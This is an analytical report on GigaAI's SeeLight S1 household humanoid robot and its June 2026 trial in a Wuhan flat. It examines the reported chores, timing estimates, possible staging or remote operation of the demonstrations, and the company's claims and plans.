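# Household chores performed by the SeeLight S1 home robot in Wuhan, June 2026

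## The SeeLight S1 robot and the Wuhan flat

On 5 June 2026, Wu Yili (武一力), a reporter for China News Service, asked a humanoid robot in a Wuhan flat to fetch bread and then heat chicken wings in a microwave. The food reached the table in under eight minutes, according to *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026).

The robot was a SeeLight S1, a two-armed machine on wheels that the Chinese company GigaAI developed for housework. Wuhan is the capital of Hubei province in central China. *中国初の家庭向け汎用ロボット、湖北省武漢市で体験運用開始* (人民網日本語版, 2026) reported a few days later that the flat has 150 square metres and is in the city's East Lake high-tech zone, also called Optics Valley. GigaAI describes the S1 as China's first general-purpose household humanoid. "General-purpose" means that one machine does many different jobs. The claim to be first is harder to check, since by July a competitor's co-founder had told 胡 (2026),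 in *机器人进家*, that more than 500 households were already paying to use the competitor's robots.

### The body, and what it can reach

The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, with a rounded body, grippers and a wheeled base. 武 found that it moved steadily and almost silently. It charges in two hours, runs for eight, and takes up less than one square metre of floor. The last figure is an upper limit, since a base a full metre wide would not fit through an ordinary interior door. Stuff, a South African technology site, looked on GigaAI's website for the robot's weight and lifting strength but found neither, even for the similar robot listed there. *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, Humanoid.guide's summary of a Fast Company article, reports the company's statement that sensors should stop the S1 immediately if it touches a child or a pet.

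Wheels are a more conservative choice than legs. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it walks, avoids obstacles and reaches for things, and a small shift in its weight can spoil its arm's aim. 李 (2026) explains in *具身智能的“形态之争”* that a wheeled base gives the arms a steady platform and leaves more computing power for seeing and grasping. It also carries more, runs longer and costs less to maintain. Of the about 91 humanoid models that companies released worldwide in the first half of 2026, 44 had wheels and 41 had two legs, the first time wheeled models outnumbered two-legged ones.

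李's argument is based on flat floors, mostly in factories, warehouses, shops and hotels. A flat on one level is similar enough for the argument to apply, but a house with stairs is not, because a machine like the S1 would have to stay on one storey. Raised door sills and the edges of thick rugs would probably cause trouble too.

A gripper works like a pair of tongs. It can close on a door handle, a packet of bread or the rim of a plate, and two grippers can hold a shirt by the shoulders, which is most of what folding needs. Grippers are poor at turning an object within the hand or holding one thing while picking up another, as fingers can. Unscrewing a jar therefore takes both arms or several fresh grasps. One of the wheeled robots in 李's survey, Fourier's GRW, comes with interchangeable grippers, suction cups and fingered hands, which suggests that its engineers did not expect one kind of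 hand to do everything. Even with grippers, the S1 chops vegetables, fries eggs and hangs up laundry in GigaAI's demonstrations, though the company chose what to show.

The changes that the S1's developers plan to make show its current limits. They told 武 that they would shrink the base by 60%, to suit narrow passages and small flats, and extend battery life by 70%. They also planned to widen the working range by 40%, so that the robot could fetch objects and wipe windows up to a height of 2.2 metres. If that 40% refers to height, the S1 now reaches to about 1.6 metres, too low for the upper shelves of many kitchen cupboards. With its current base, the S1 would have had a harder time in a small kitchen than in the Wuhan flat, which is a generous 150 square metres.

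### The company and its names

SeeLight is a sub-brand of GigaAI. Its chief executive, Zhu Zheng, is also GigaAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The brand's Chinese name, 拾光 (Shiguang), literally means "gathering light" and sounds the same as the Chinese word for time. *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), a company text published by 中华网, explains the name as a wish that families might pick up the time they lose to housework. Chinese reports call the robot "Shiguang S1". Users address it as "Xiaoguang", or "little light", as in the order quoted at the start of Shen and Du's Global Times article, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026).

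GigaAI's Chinese name is 极佳视界, and the World Robot Conference's exhibitor list names it as Beijing GigaAI Technology Co., Ltd. Its founder and chief executive, Huang Guan, previously ran visual perception at Horizon Robotics, a maker of chips for self-driving cars, according to Dou's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* (2026). Dou and 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026) both date the company to 2023, so Humanoid.guide's founding date of 2025 is probably a mistake. The 香港商報 article also reports that Huawei's investment arm joined a funding round in November 2025.

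In China Daily, Chen and Liu's *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (2026) attributes the S1 to Hubei Giga World Robot Co, a Wuhan firm, and never mentions GigaAI. The people are the same, though. The article lists Zhu Zheng as the firm's co-founder and chief scientist and Ye Yun as its head of research and development. Ye has the same post at GigaAI in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*, a Science and Technology Daily feature by 房, 龙 and colleagues (2026). The Wuhan firm is evidently GigaAI's local company, whatever the exact legal tie. GigaAI also had two partners in Hubei for the S1, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance, according to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026).

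The Lumen S1, Astribot S1 and Galbot S1 are different products from the SeeLight S1. The Astribot S1, from a Shenzhen company, peels vegetables and stacks cups at high speed in the video covered in IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Shows Superhuman Speed, Precision*. The Galbot S1 in 李's survey is an industrial machine that lifts up to 50 kilograms.

### From the launch to the visit

GigaAI presented the S1 in Wuhan on 20 May 2026. Testing began on 31 May in Guanggu Zhiyu, a residential complex in Optics Valley. 房 and colleagues call the housing "talent apartments", which Chinese cities offer to attract qualified workers. The reporter visited on 5 June, in the first week of the test.

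房 and colleagues describe the site as a real home environment. Shen and Du call it a model apartment and say the robots learned their chores there in less than a month of training. These descriptions can both be true, since a furnished show flat has real cupboards and a real microwave. But no family lives there to move the furniture or leave toys on the floor, and the robots had already practised in the flat by 5 June.

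It is unclear how many robots were at work by then. 武 reports that the first hundred were already in the community for large-scale testing. Ten days later Dou, working from the company's announcement, reported about 100 orders, with mass delivery to begin in the following quarter. The trial in residents' own homes was also planned for the third quarter.

### The S1 and the Maker H01

GigaAI's published measurements are for a different robot, the Maker H01. How far they apply to the S1 depends on how similar the two robots are, and the evidence about their similarity is indirect.

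Stuff found only the H01 on GigaAI's website and thought it "extremely similar-looking" to the S1. Dou treats them as two products, the S1 for homes and the H01 for industry, but Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries* shows that GigaAI intended the H01 for industrial, commercial and domestic use from the start. The company unveiled the H01 in November 2025 and sent the first unit to the Hubei innovation centre, which later became its partner on the S1.

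The training data for GigaBrain-0.7, the August 2026 version of GigaAI's robot-control model, provide another clue. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists recordings from 16 types of robot. The H01 accounts for 866,864 recorded runs and almost 44% of all the video frames, and a second GigaAI device, the Maker M01, supplies another 20%. The S1 is not listed. Yet Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, a summary of GigaAI's data programme, names the S1 and the M01 as the machines that collect real-robot data, with the S1 in place of the paper's H01. Perhaps GigaAI files the S1's recordings under the H01 because the two share a body, or perhaps the S1's recordings were not used in that training run.

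The people overlap as well. Shang Dengke, who spoke to 武 as the S1's project manager, shares a name with an author listed on GigaBrain-0.7, as do Zhu Zheng and Ye Yun. According to Dou, GigaAI also built both robots on its GigaBrain and GigaWorld models.

It is unclear from this whether the S1 is a renamed H01, a household variant or a new design. Because the two robots share software, the H01 results are the closest available guide to how an S1 might perform. Differences in arm length, camera position or gripper could still change the results, because the model has to produce movements that fit a particular body.

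### Why a robot can dance before it can tidy up

Humanoid robots were doing somersaults on Chinese television well before any of them could reliably handle a glass of water. Zhu told Shen and Du that this is because dancing draws on a robot's "cerebellum" and housework on its "brain". A dance is a fixed sequence of movements that engineers can rehearse in simulation as often as they like, and on stage the robot touches little besides the floor. Housework requires the robot to work out what is in front of it, plan, act, and adapt when the next room looks different. Zhu sells household robots, so he has a reason to call housework harder than acrobatics, but researchers outside the company agree with him about the difficulty.

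Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whom Shen and Du also cite, connects it with Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform adult intellectual tasks and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a small child. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and grasping in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Li says Go or mathematics can be easier for a machine than picking up an object or folding clothes.

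The paradox does not explain the dancing, though, since dancing is as physical as folding a shirt. Folding is different because the robot has to handle loose objects that are never in quite the same place or state. In the feature by 房 and colleagues, Ye Yun gives the example of asking a robot to pass a glass of water from the table. The robot has no difficulty with the sentence itself, but to carry it out, it must do several things the instruction doesn't mention: locate the glass in three dimensions, grip it hard enough to hold it without breaking it, move smoothly if it is full, and let go only when the other person has hold of it. Chen Yingying of the Chinese Academy of Sciences adds the example of a half-full glass at the edge of the table, where the robot should also infer that a light knock will send it over.

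The things on a table also change. It may hold a glass one day and fruit, toys or medicine the next, and children and pets move things around. Programming a robot separately for each home is unworkable under those conditions, so GigaAI and its competitors train general models instead. They are short of training data, because nobody has a store of recorded housework comparable to the internet text available to language models. Chen Yihao, who runs a robot-training centre in Zhejiang, told 房 and colleagues that collecting enough data by traditional methods might take more than a hundred years.

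### Terms for the model and for its results

GigaAI trains a series of vision-language-action models called GigaBrain. These neural networks take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Ye and colleagues write that engineers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text and adapt it to produce actions. For the glass of water, the input would be the view of the table and the spoken request, and the output would be the next short stretch of arm and gripper movement.

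A world model predicts how a scene will change, for instance that a glass will tip if the gripper catches its rim. GigaBrain-0.7's world model generates an image of the state the robot should reach next and estimates how far the task has progressed.

In Chinese press reports on the S1, "subtask" means a whole household chore, such as heating food, but in the GigaBrain papers it means one step within a chore, such as opening the microwave door. The difference matters for any reliability figure, because a success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, and heating food takes more than ten steps by 武's count. If each of ten steps worked 95% of the time, failures were independent and the robot could not retry, the whole chore would succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

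An intervention is a human taking over or correcting the robot during a task. Engineers value interventions as training material, and Ye and colleagues use these corrections to improve their model. In a test, interventions make the result harder to interpret, because a run in which someone nudged the plate back into reach can still end with hot food on the table. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how often they intervened.

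## What the robots did in front of the reporter on 5 June

武 told the robot, "Get me some bread, then heat the chicken wings in the microwave," and the food was on the dining table within eight minutes. Washing dishes, folding clothes and wiping tables appear only in the article's list of seven chores the robot can do, and the reporter does not claim to have watched them.

Shen and Du, who wrote two days after the visit and credit China News Service, describe two S1s working at the same time. One fetched the food, heated the wings, cleared the table and loaded the dishes into a dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. None of the clearing, loading or laundry is in 武's article. Shen and Du may have used a second report from the agency, or added what Zhu Zheng told them when they interviewed him that Sunday. The evidence that a reporter watched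 a robot heat the wings is therefore better than the evidence that a reporter watched one fold the laundry.

| Robot | Chore | Order | Result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First S1 | Fetch bread | "Get me some bread" or "please prepare breakfast" | Bread on the dining table | Under 8 minutes, together with the wings | 武; Shen and Du |
| First S1 | Heat chicken wings | "Then heat the chicken wings in the microwave" or "please prepare breakfast" | Heated wings on the dining table | Under 8 minutes, together with the bread | 武; Shen and Du |
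| First S1 | Clear the table | None given | Empty table | None given | Shen and Du |
| First S1 | Load the dishwasher | None given | Dishes in the dishwasher | None given | Shen and Du |
| Second S1 | Put away laundry | None given | Clothes out of the dryer, folded and in the wardrobe | None given | Shen and Du |

The clearing and loading presumably came after the eight minutes, since the timing ended when the food reached the table. Neither account gives the number of dishes or says whether the robot also started the machine. "Washing dishes" on 武's list may well mean this chore. Scrubbing a slippery plate at a sink would be much harder for a gripper than putting one in a rack, and nobody reports seeing an S1 scrub one.

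The lack of a reported time matters more for the laundry. Shen and Du mention that users of other household robots have complained about slow folding, and "clothes" could mean two T-shirts or a week's washing. The two robots also shared the work, so a single S1 would have had to do breakfast and the laundry one after the other.

### Heating the wings, step by step

Of the ten-odd steps in heating food, 武 names only grasping, opening and closing the door, and timing. The table below lists twelve steps, with the others inferred from what the job requires. GigaAI may divide the task differently.

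| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the counter | Shen and Du |
| 2. Find the wings | Inferred |
| 3. Grasp the wings or their dish | 武 ("grasping") |
| 4. Open the microwave door | 武 ("opening and closing the door") |
| 5. Put the dish inside | Inferred |
| 6. Close the door | 武 ("opening and closing the door") |
| 7. Set the time and start the microwave | 武 ("timing"); pressing the button or turning the dial is inferred |
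| 8. Wait for the heating to finish | Inferred, though "timing" may include it |
| 9. Open the door again | Inferred |
| 10. Take out the hot dish | Inferred |
| 11. Carry it to the dining table | Inferred from the food's arrival there |
| 12. Put it down | Inferred from the food's arrival there |

Shen and Du write that the robot rolled to a counter and picked up the bread, and their photo caption describes it moving to a counter and picking up the chicken as well. If the wings were already on the counter, the job was easier, because the robot didn't have to open and search a refrigerator. Shen and Du also call the food "fried chicken", which suggests that the robot was reheating cooked meat. The accounts do not mention a dish, but the robot probably moved the wings on one, because picking them up one at a time with a gripper would have taken many more steps.

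Some of the inferred steps are among the harder ones. To put a plate into a microwave, the robot has to keep it level while the gripper and part of the arm go into a narrow box. The door is also awkward to open because it swings on a hinge, so a gripper that pulls the handle in a straight line will slip off or drag the whole oven forward. Some microwaves have a push-button door, which would have been easier. Setting the time requires different movements on a dial than on a flat touch panel.

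The steps also depend on one another. If the robot leaves the microwave door slightly open in step 6, the microwave will not start in step 7, and a robot that does not detect this will wait while the plate stays cold. The robot can therefore get from the order to hot food without help only if it checks some of its work along the way or nothing goes wrong. The two accounts do not make clear which happened.

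### Where the eight minutes went

Eight minutes averages 40 seconds for each of the twelve assumed steps, but the robot could only wait for the microwave during part of that time. If the wait was two minutes, a reasonable guess for a small plate of cooked wings, the remaining six minutes average 30 seconds a step, or 33 if the waiting is itself one of the twelve.

These averages are probably too high, because the eight minutes also covered fetching the bread, whereas 武's ten-odd steps cover only the heating. Suppose that fetching the bread took four more steps (driving to it, grasping it, carrying it and putting it down). The 360 seconds then cover 16 steps, at 22.5 seconds each. "Under eight minutes" is also an upper limit. The run probably took between seven and eight minutes, since the reporter would probably have written "under seven" if it had been shorter. At seven minutes, the average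 drops to about 19 seconds per step.

The calculation changes again if the robot fetched the bread while the wings were heating, because it would then have been working for more of the eight minutes. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, 戴 and 张 (2026), in *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房”*, watched a robot from another company, Galbot, do something similar when it put bread in a toaster and poured a drink while the bread toasted. But the reporter in Wuhan had asked for the bread first, so a robot that followed the order literally would have finished with the bread before starting on the wings.

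A person in the same kitchen would need perhaps a minute for the handling, plus the two minutes of heating, though nobody timed a person in the flat. By this estimate, the S1 took up to 2.7 times as long as a person from order to table, and about six times as long for the handling alone. If the wings needed only one minute in the microwave, the robot would have taken four times as long in total and seven times as long for the handling.

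The robot's slowness matters less if the user can do something else meanwhile. Someone who finds it hard to stand, or who is busy with a child, may not mind waiting eight minutes for breakfast, but a user who has to stay nearby in case the robot drops a plate would save time by heating the wings themselves. Neither account mentions whether anyone had to watch the robot.

### Two versions of the order

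Shen and Du open their article with a different order: "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast." The difference affects how much planning the robot did.

The reporter's order outlined the job by naming two foods and an appliance and giving the sequence. The reporter had also decided that only the chicken needed heating. The robot still had to work out some details, such as where the bread was, how long to heat the wings and where to put the food, since the order did not mention the dining table.

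With "prepare breakfast", those choices would fall to the robot. It would have to find out what food was in the kitchen, choose something suitable and decide what to do with it. A good breakfast from that order could be much stronger evidence of planning, or weaker evidence if engineers had stored a fixed routine under the word "breakfast". One way to test this would be to replace the bread with yoghurt. A robot that plans should then serve something else, while one with a stored routine would still look for bread. Neither account describes such a test.

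The menu makes the shorter order, "prepare breakfast", less likely. Chicken wings are an odd thing for a robot to choose for breakfast, and 武 had requested both foods by name. 武 was in the flat and quotes an order given in person, and 人民網日本語版 repeats the two-part version. Shen and Du were working at least partly from someone else's report, and details can change when journalists retell a story. The Japanese article, for example, gives 武's "上千次", a thousand or more rounds of training for each step, as several thousand. "Prepare breakfast" may have begun as a summary of the scene, or the team may have given that order in a separate demonstration. The timed run is best judged on the two-part order.

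Two other companies' robots illustrate the same difference. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 胡 heard a visitor ask Fourier's GR-3, a two-legged humanoid, to fetch an apple. It walked to a dining table and picked one up. At another stand, Moz1, a robot from Spirit AI (千寻智能), responded to "tidy the living room" by looking around, then moving a cola from a table to a refrigerator and carrying a bowl to a dishwasher. The order mentioned none of those objects, so the robot's software had to select them.

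The breakfast order in Wuhan is more like the apple task than the living-room task, although it took more steps to carry out. Even Moz1's performance is limited evidence of planning, because the bowl was a prop and the company had furnished the stand. Staff from both companies told 胡 that the chores were demonstrations and that the companies had no plans yet to put the robots in homes.

### The flat and what was in it

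Shen and Du call the flat a "model apartment", while 武's article calls it an apartment, and other descriptions of the trial do not settle which term fits better. Before the trial began, Humanoid.guide reported a plan to put the first 100 robots in employees' homes at the end of May. The flat could conceivably have been one of those homes, though neither account of the visit mentions a resident. It was not one of the ordinary households that GigaAI wanted to recruit later, because *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a reprint of Chen and Liu's China Daily article, describes that stage as still to come.

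A familiar flat makes both the planning and the movements easier. According to 武, the S1 scans a new home when it first enters, building a three-dimensional map and identifying the furniture. It had presumably done this well before the reporter arrived, so the eight minutes probably did not include mapping. The robot would already have had the positions of the counter, the microwave and the dining table. Since the robots had trained in the flat, this one had probably also practised on that microwave. In a stranger's home, the same order might require it to search for the microwave and open a type of door it had never handled.

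The map covers furniture, but people move food around, so the S1 would still have needed its cameras to find the bread. A packet alone at the front of a clear counter is easier to see and grasp than one behind a kettle, under a tea towel or in a full cupboard. Neither account identifies who set out the bread, the wings and the dishes, or who filled the dryer. In a demonstration the developer's staff normally do this, and they can make the robot's job much easier by choosing where to put things.

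The request may also have been familiar. In the promotional video that People's Daily Online describes, an S1 warms bread in a microwave and places food on the dining table, and 武's order was a small variation on those chores. The article does not make clear whether the reporter thought of the order unprompted or chose it from the team's suggestions.

The Galbot stand in Beijing had a simple check for this kind of preparation. 戴 and 张 report that staff moved the bread, took away the kettle and shifted the cups while the robot was working, and that it stopped, found the objects again, changed its path and carried on. The staff worked for Galbot, so they could have avoided changes the robot couldn't handle. Still, the test made it less likely that the robot was repeating a recorded path. Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 also keeps working when someone deliberately disrupts it, but neither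 account of the Wuhan visit describes anyone moving objects while a robot was working.

### Attempts, help and remote control

Neither account includes the number of attempts, so a single success reveals little about reliability. If the S1 could finish the breakfast run half the time, a reporter would have a 50% chance of seeing it succeed in one attempt, and an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) if the team could make up to three independent attempts. The same article could therefore describe a robot that succeeds half the time or one that succeeds 95% of the time.

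Neither account mentions a missed grasp, a dropped item or a pause. That is weak evidence that there were none, because short news articles seldom record such things. If the gripper missed the door handle twice before catching it, for example, the eight minutes included a recovery, which is a useful ability in a home. Otherwise, if everything worked the first time, 19 to 40 seconds a step was the robot's normal pace.

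Help from a person in the room is easier to rule out than help from elsewhere. If someone had pushed the plate back into reach, it would have happened in front of the reporter, who would have had good reason to mention it. But a remote operator could have watched through the robot's cameras and guided its arms from another room. Robot developers often have the equipment for this because they use remote control to record training demonstrations. From the sofa, a robot controlled this way might look much like one running by itself.

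In its public statements, the company does not directly address whether a remote operator controlled the robot during the eight minutes that 武 reported. Zhu told Shen and Du that the robot "is not completing pre-written scripts", and Ye made the same point to China Daily, but a remotely operated robot does not follow a script either. Zhu also told Shen and Du that the S1 interprets a request, plans the steps and controls its own body to carry them out, which does describe a robot working alone, and 武 writes that the S1 can complete its seven chores "independently". Both are general descriptions of the robot, and neither is specifically about those eight minutes.

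The photograph with Shen and Du's article, which shows the robot with the chicken, came from Zhu, so independent pictures of the run would help. A still can show an S1 at a counter with food, but not how many attempts came before it or who was controlling the arms. Continuous video from the order to the table would show any missed grasps, restarts or human intervention. To rule out a remote operator, a visitor would also need to see the control equipment, or ask the team to disconnect the robot from the network and repeat the order. This test would be fair only if the S1 runs its models on board, because disconnection would also stop a robot that relies on a remote server for computing.

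## What the maker says the robot can do, and how the household trial went on

武 reports that the S1 can do seven chores on its own, but names only four: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and wiping tables. GigaAI's promotional video shows much more. In it, according to People's Daily Online, an S1 makes the bed and serves a cooked breakfast, then cleans and does the laundry after the people at home leave for work. Shang Dengke, the project manager, told 武 that his team was still teaching the robot some skills in June.

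| Part of the housework | Chores the S1 reportedly does alone | Chores in the promotional video | Skills the team was still teaching in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Heat food | Warm bread, stir-fry tomatoes and eggs, pour milk, serve | None named |
| Dishes and tables | Wash dishes, wipe tables | None named | None named |
| Laundry | Fold clothes | Load the washing machine, hang up the washing, fold it | None named |
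| Bedroom and living room | None named | Make the bed, straighten the sofa and tea table | Tidy toys |
| Bathroom | None named | Tidy up, clean the toilet | None named |
| Fish and plants | None named | Feed the fish, water the plants | Feed goldfish, arrange flowers |

Only two of the four named chores, heating food and folding clothes, clearly appear in the video. The video shows twelve chores if serving counts as part of making breakfast. Even if all three unnamed chores come from the video, and straightening the tea table counts as wiping it, six of the twelve would be missing from the list of seven. GigaAI may count more broadly, for instance by treating all the laundry as one chore, but seven chores would hardly cover the whole day in the video.

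In early July, 房 and colleagues gave a more modest list of what the S1 could do than the video did. They wrote that it could sort and fold clothes, take out and put away tableware, tidy the kitchen, return things on a table to their places, carry items between rooms and keep people company. They did not list cooking, making beds or cleaning toilets.

### The fish in the video

The video shows the robot feeding fish, a skill the team was still teaching it on 5 June. The China Daily article about the video came out three days later, so GigaAI almost certainly filmed the feeding before the robot could do it reliably. The scene may still be genuine, since a robot can drop food into a tank once on camera but miss the water, or tip in far too much, on most other days. The team may also have been teaching it to use a different tank.

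The video must consist of separate shots, because laundry takes hours to dry, and separate shots can make an unreliable robot look dependable. If the S1 succeeded at each of the twelve chores only 30% of the time, a film crew would need about 40 takes, or a few days' work, to get one good shot of each. The chance that the robot would complete all twelve in a row would be 0.3¹², or about one in two million.

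A chore in the video is therefore evidence that the S1's arms and grippers can make the necessary movements, even if a person was steering them, but it is weak evidence that an owner could order that chore in everyday use. 武's list is a better guide to what an owner could order, although it also gives no success rates.

In the video, the robot disinfects its grippers with wet wipes after cleaning the toilet, which suggests that GigaAI has thought about how the robot would be used over a whole day in a home. The robot has to do this every time because it handles food with the same two grippers, and a missed wipe would be harder to notice than a mistake like dropping a plate.

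### Disturbance, moved furniture and practice

Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 keeps working when someone deliberately disrupts it. An outsider could test this by having the robot heat food repeatedly and interfering in a randomly chosen half of the runs, for example by shutting the microwave door, moving the plate or standing in the way. The test would need many runs. With ten of each kind, nine successes without interference against seven with it could easily be chance, whereas 45 against 35 in 50 of each probably would not be.

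However, the S1 is supposed to stop when it touches a child or a pet, so carrying on is not always the right response. A fair test would count the robot as failing if it kept pushing against a person's arm, and would check whether it resumed the chore once the person had moved away.

Ye also claims that the robot detects rearranged furniture and adjusts in real time. According to 武, however, the user tells the robot to relearn its surroundings, and it updates its map within a few minutes. Both accounts may be true if the robot steers around a shifted chair by itself but needs the spoken prompt after a bigger change. A tester could check by moving the microwave to another counter without telling the robot, then asking it for hot food.

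Ye also says that the S1 adapts to the layouts of different homes. This is a much stronger claim, and rearranging one flat cannot establish it. The robot has to work in many homes that its developers did not use for training, because twenty runs in one kitchen only show how it performs in that kitchen. Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, published results from such a test in September. Its robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes not used for training, and completed the whole task about 56% of the time, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026), an article in the People's Daily overseas edition. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics told 龚 that this showed progress but was clearly short of the reliability that a commercial product needs. GigaAI has not published a comparable figure for the S1.

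Ye also says the S1 "keeps learning through daily use and becomes smarter over time". This could mean that each robot gets better at its own household's chores, or that GigaAI collects recordings from many homes, with the users' consent, and sends out better software. To separate the two, a tester could measure one robot's success rate at a chore on its first day in a home and again a month later, with the same objects in the same places. A second robot would spend the month in storage, receive the same software updates, and then try the chore in the same home. If it did as well as the first, the improvement came from the updates and not from the first robot's practice.

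### Where the hundred robots were

Nearly every account of the trial includes the number 100, but they differ on where the robots were and when families would get them. Despite its title, eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) reports that the robots had begun work in model homes. 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), a trade report on GigaAI's fundraising, also mentions an order for 100 units.

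| Published | Source | Robots already placed, or about to be | Plan for ordinary homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Humanoid.guide | First 100 to go to employees' homes at the end of May | Free placements in Wuhan in the first half of 2027 |
| 7 June | 武 | First 100 already in the community | 100 free trial places in Wuhan, third quarter of 2026 |
| 7 June | Shen and Du | First 100 in "household testing" | Trials in real households from the third quarter |
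| 8 June | People's Daily Online | None mentioned | 100 robots to ordinary households from the third quarter |
| 15 June | 智东西 | Order for 100 units | Large-scale operation from the third quarter |
| 2 July | 房 and colleagues | S1 in one Optics Valley complex since 31 May, no number given | Residents' homes, in batches, from the third quarter |

Some of the conflict disappears if there were two groups of 100. 武's article mentions both a hundred robots for testing inside the community and a hundred free places for families later. "Employees' homes" and "the community" may even be the same place, because the community's flats are for qualified workers and a technology company's staff might well live there. When Shen and Du write that the robots had entered household testing, they cannot mean testing with ordinary families, because they say that would start in the third quarter.

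There were probably not a hundred S1s at work by 5 June, sixteen days after the launch. The press accounts describe only two robots in action. If the roughly 100 orders in Dou's report were for the community's robots, most had yet to arrive when 武 visited, because mass delivery had not started. The safest reading is that some S1s were working in one housing complex in June and that none had yet gone to an ordinary family.

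The dates for trials in ordinary homes are harder to reconcile. Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid* and Humanoid.guide both put family testing in 2027. 武's wording is consistent with families applying in the third quarter of 2026 and receiving their robots later. But Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the trials themselves would open to households that quarter, and 房 and colleagues repeated this in July. After the launch, GigaAI probably brought the plan forward by at least three months.

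The company received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to take part in the trial, about twenty for each place. One came from a woman exhausted by caring for two children and her elderly parents. A couple, both aged 75, wanted help with cooking and cleaning, reminders to take their medicine, and someone to chat with. Another applicant had two dogs and two cats that kept wrecking the house. Zhu said the company would choose a range of family types, and 武 reports that the places were for homes with old people, children or pets.

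Such homes would be a much harder test for the S1 than the Wuhan flat was. They would also expose the gap between the video and 武's list of seven chores, since the older couple mainly wanted it to cook, which is in the video but not on the list.

### From July to December

By early December 2026, no reports had appeared of an S1 in an ordinary household, a family's experience with one, or the launch of its successor, the SeeLight S2. The user complaints in eWeek's June article are those Shen and Du reported about robot housekeeping services in general.

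The household trial is more likely to have been delayed than to have succeeded without publicity. GigaAI had announced its orders, its trial and its successor model within a month of the launch, so silence about a success would be unusual. It also had reason to publicise good news, since its founder, Huang Guan, said in the summer that the company was discussing a Hong Kong share listing as early as 2026, according to 香港商報.

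Safety and reliability are likelier reasons for a delay than the cost of the robots. Ye told 房 and colleagues that putting robots safely into ordinary families' hands would take long testing in real settings. At roughly 200,000 yuan each, the current price implied by eWeek's figures, the hundred S1s for the free trial would cost 20 million yuan. That is less than 1% of the approximately 3.5 billion yuan GigaAI had raised between March and June.

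In the third quarter GigaAI released a different robot, the Maker L01, a two-legged machine for research and competitions. It weighs 42 kilograms and can run at up to four metres a second and turn somersaults, skills that Zhu had contrasted with housework in June.

On 25 August, a company text in 中华网 announced a partnership with Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls. The partners planned to try out robots in the malls as greeters, guides and patrols, none of which involves housework, and to explore opening shops where visitors could meet the robots. The only homes the text mentions for the S1 are still those in the Optics Valley complex.

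Other companies have openly chosen to start outside the home. At a forum in Wuzhen in November, Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, called the home the end point for such robots. 龚 reports that Huang thought it more realistic to develop their abilities in hotels and serviced apartments first. GigaAI's malls would serve a similar purpose, although greeting shoppers would not give a robot practice at household chores such as loading a dishwasher.

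Only planned figures are available for the S2's size, battery life and reach, and they match the changes the developers described to 武. A 70% longer battery life would mean 13.6 hours instead of eight. The 60% cut applies to the volume of the base, so its width and length would each shrink by about 37% if its height stayed the same, or by about 26% if all three dimensions shrank equally. A base 70 centimetres wide, for example, would shrink to between 44 and 52 centimetres.

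These changes conflict with one another. A narrower base tips more easily, especially when the arms are holding something at the planned height of 2.2 metres. The weight of a bigger battery low down would steady it, but the battery would have to fit into less than half the space. More efficient motors or denser cells could help. Still, a launch within four months of the S1's would have been quick for such a demanding set of changes.

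智东西's report suggests that GigaAI saw the S1 as an early version. The company expected the S2 and S3 to be its breakthrough in household robots, and planned to take advance orders for a "founder's edition" when it launched the S2. It also scheduled GigaBrain-1 for the third quarter, while the model it published in August was GigaBrain-0.7.

### Prices and dates

According to eWeek, Zhu hoped to bring the hardware cost below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) by June 2027, roughly half the current price. According to Humanoid.guide, the robot will reach shops that same month at about $15,000. If both figures are right, and the cost only just meets its target, GigaAI would have about $300 per robot for delivery, repairs and other expenses. However, one figure may be a journalist's restatement of the other. People in the company's survey found a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable, so even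 the target cost is at the top of that range.

Shang said household robots might become as ordinary as cars in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, expected humanoids in expensive housing and care homes within one to three years, and in ordinary homes over five years or more. Morgan Stanley's forecast of more than a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050 covers every kind of work and has little bearing on the S1.

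The industry also expects the first robots to be three to five years away from ordinary homes, as 龚 reported in November. Those robots would patrol the home, fetch things, do simple tidying and give older people non-medical help. The listed tasks do not include cooking, laundry or cleaning the toilet.

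## How a spoken request becomes a sequence of steps

The reports from the Wuhan flat do not name the version of GigaBrain the S1 was running on 5 June. The GigaBrain-0.7 paper, GigaAI's most detailed description of how its robots plan, came out in August, more than two months after the visit. The robot may have been running an early copy of that model, an older version, or software that GigaAI has not described publicly.

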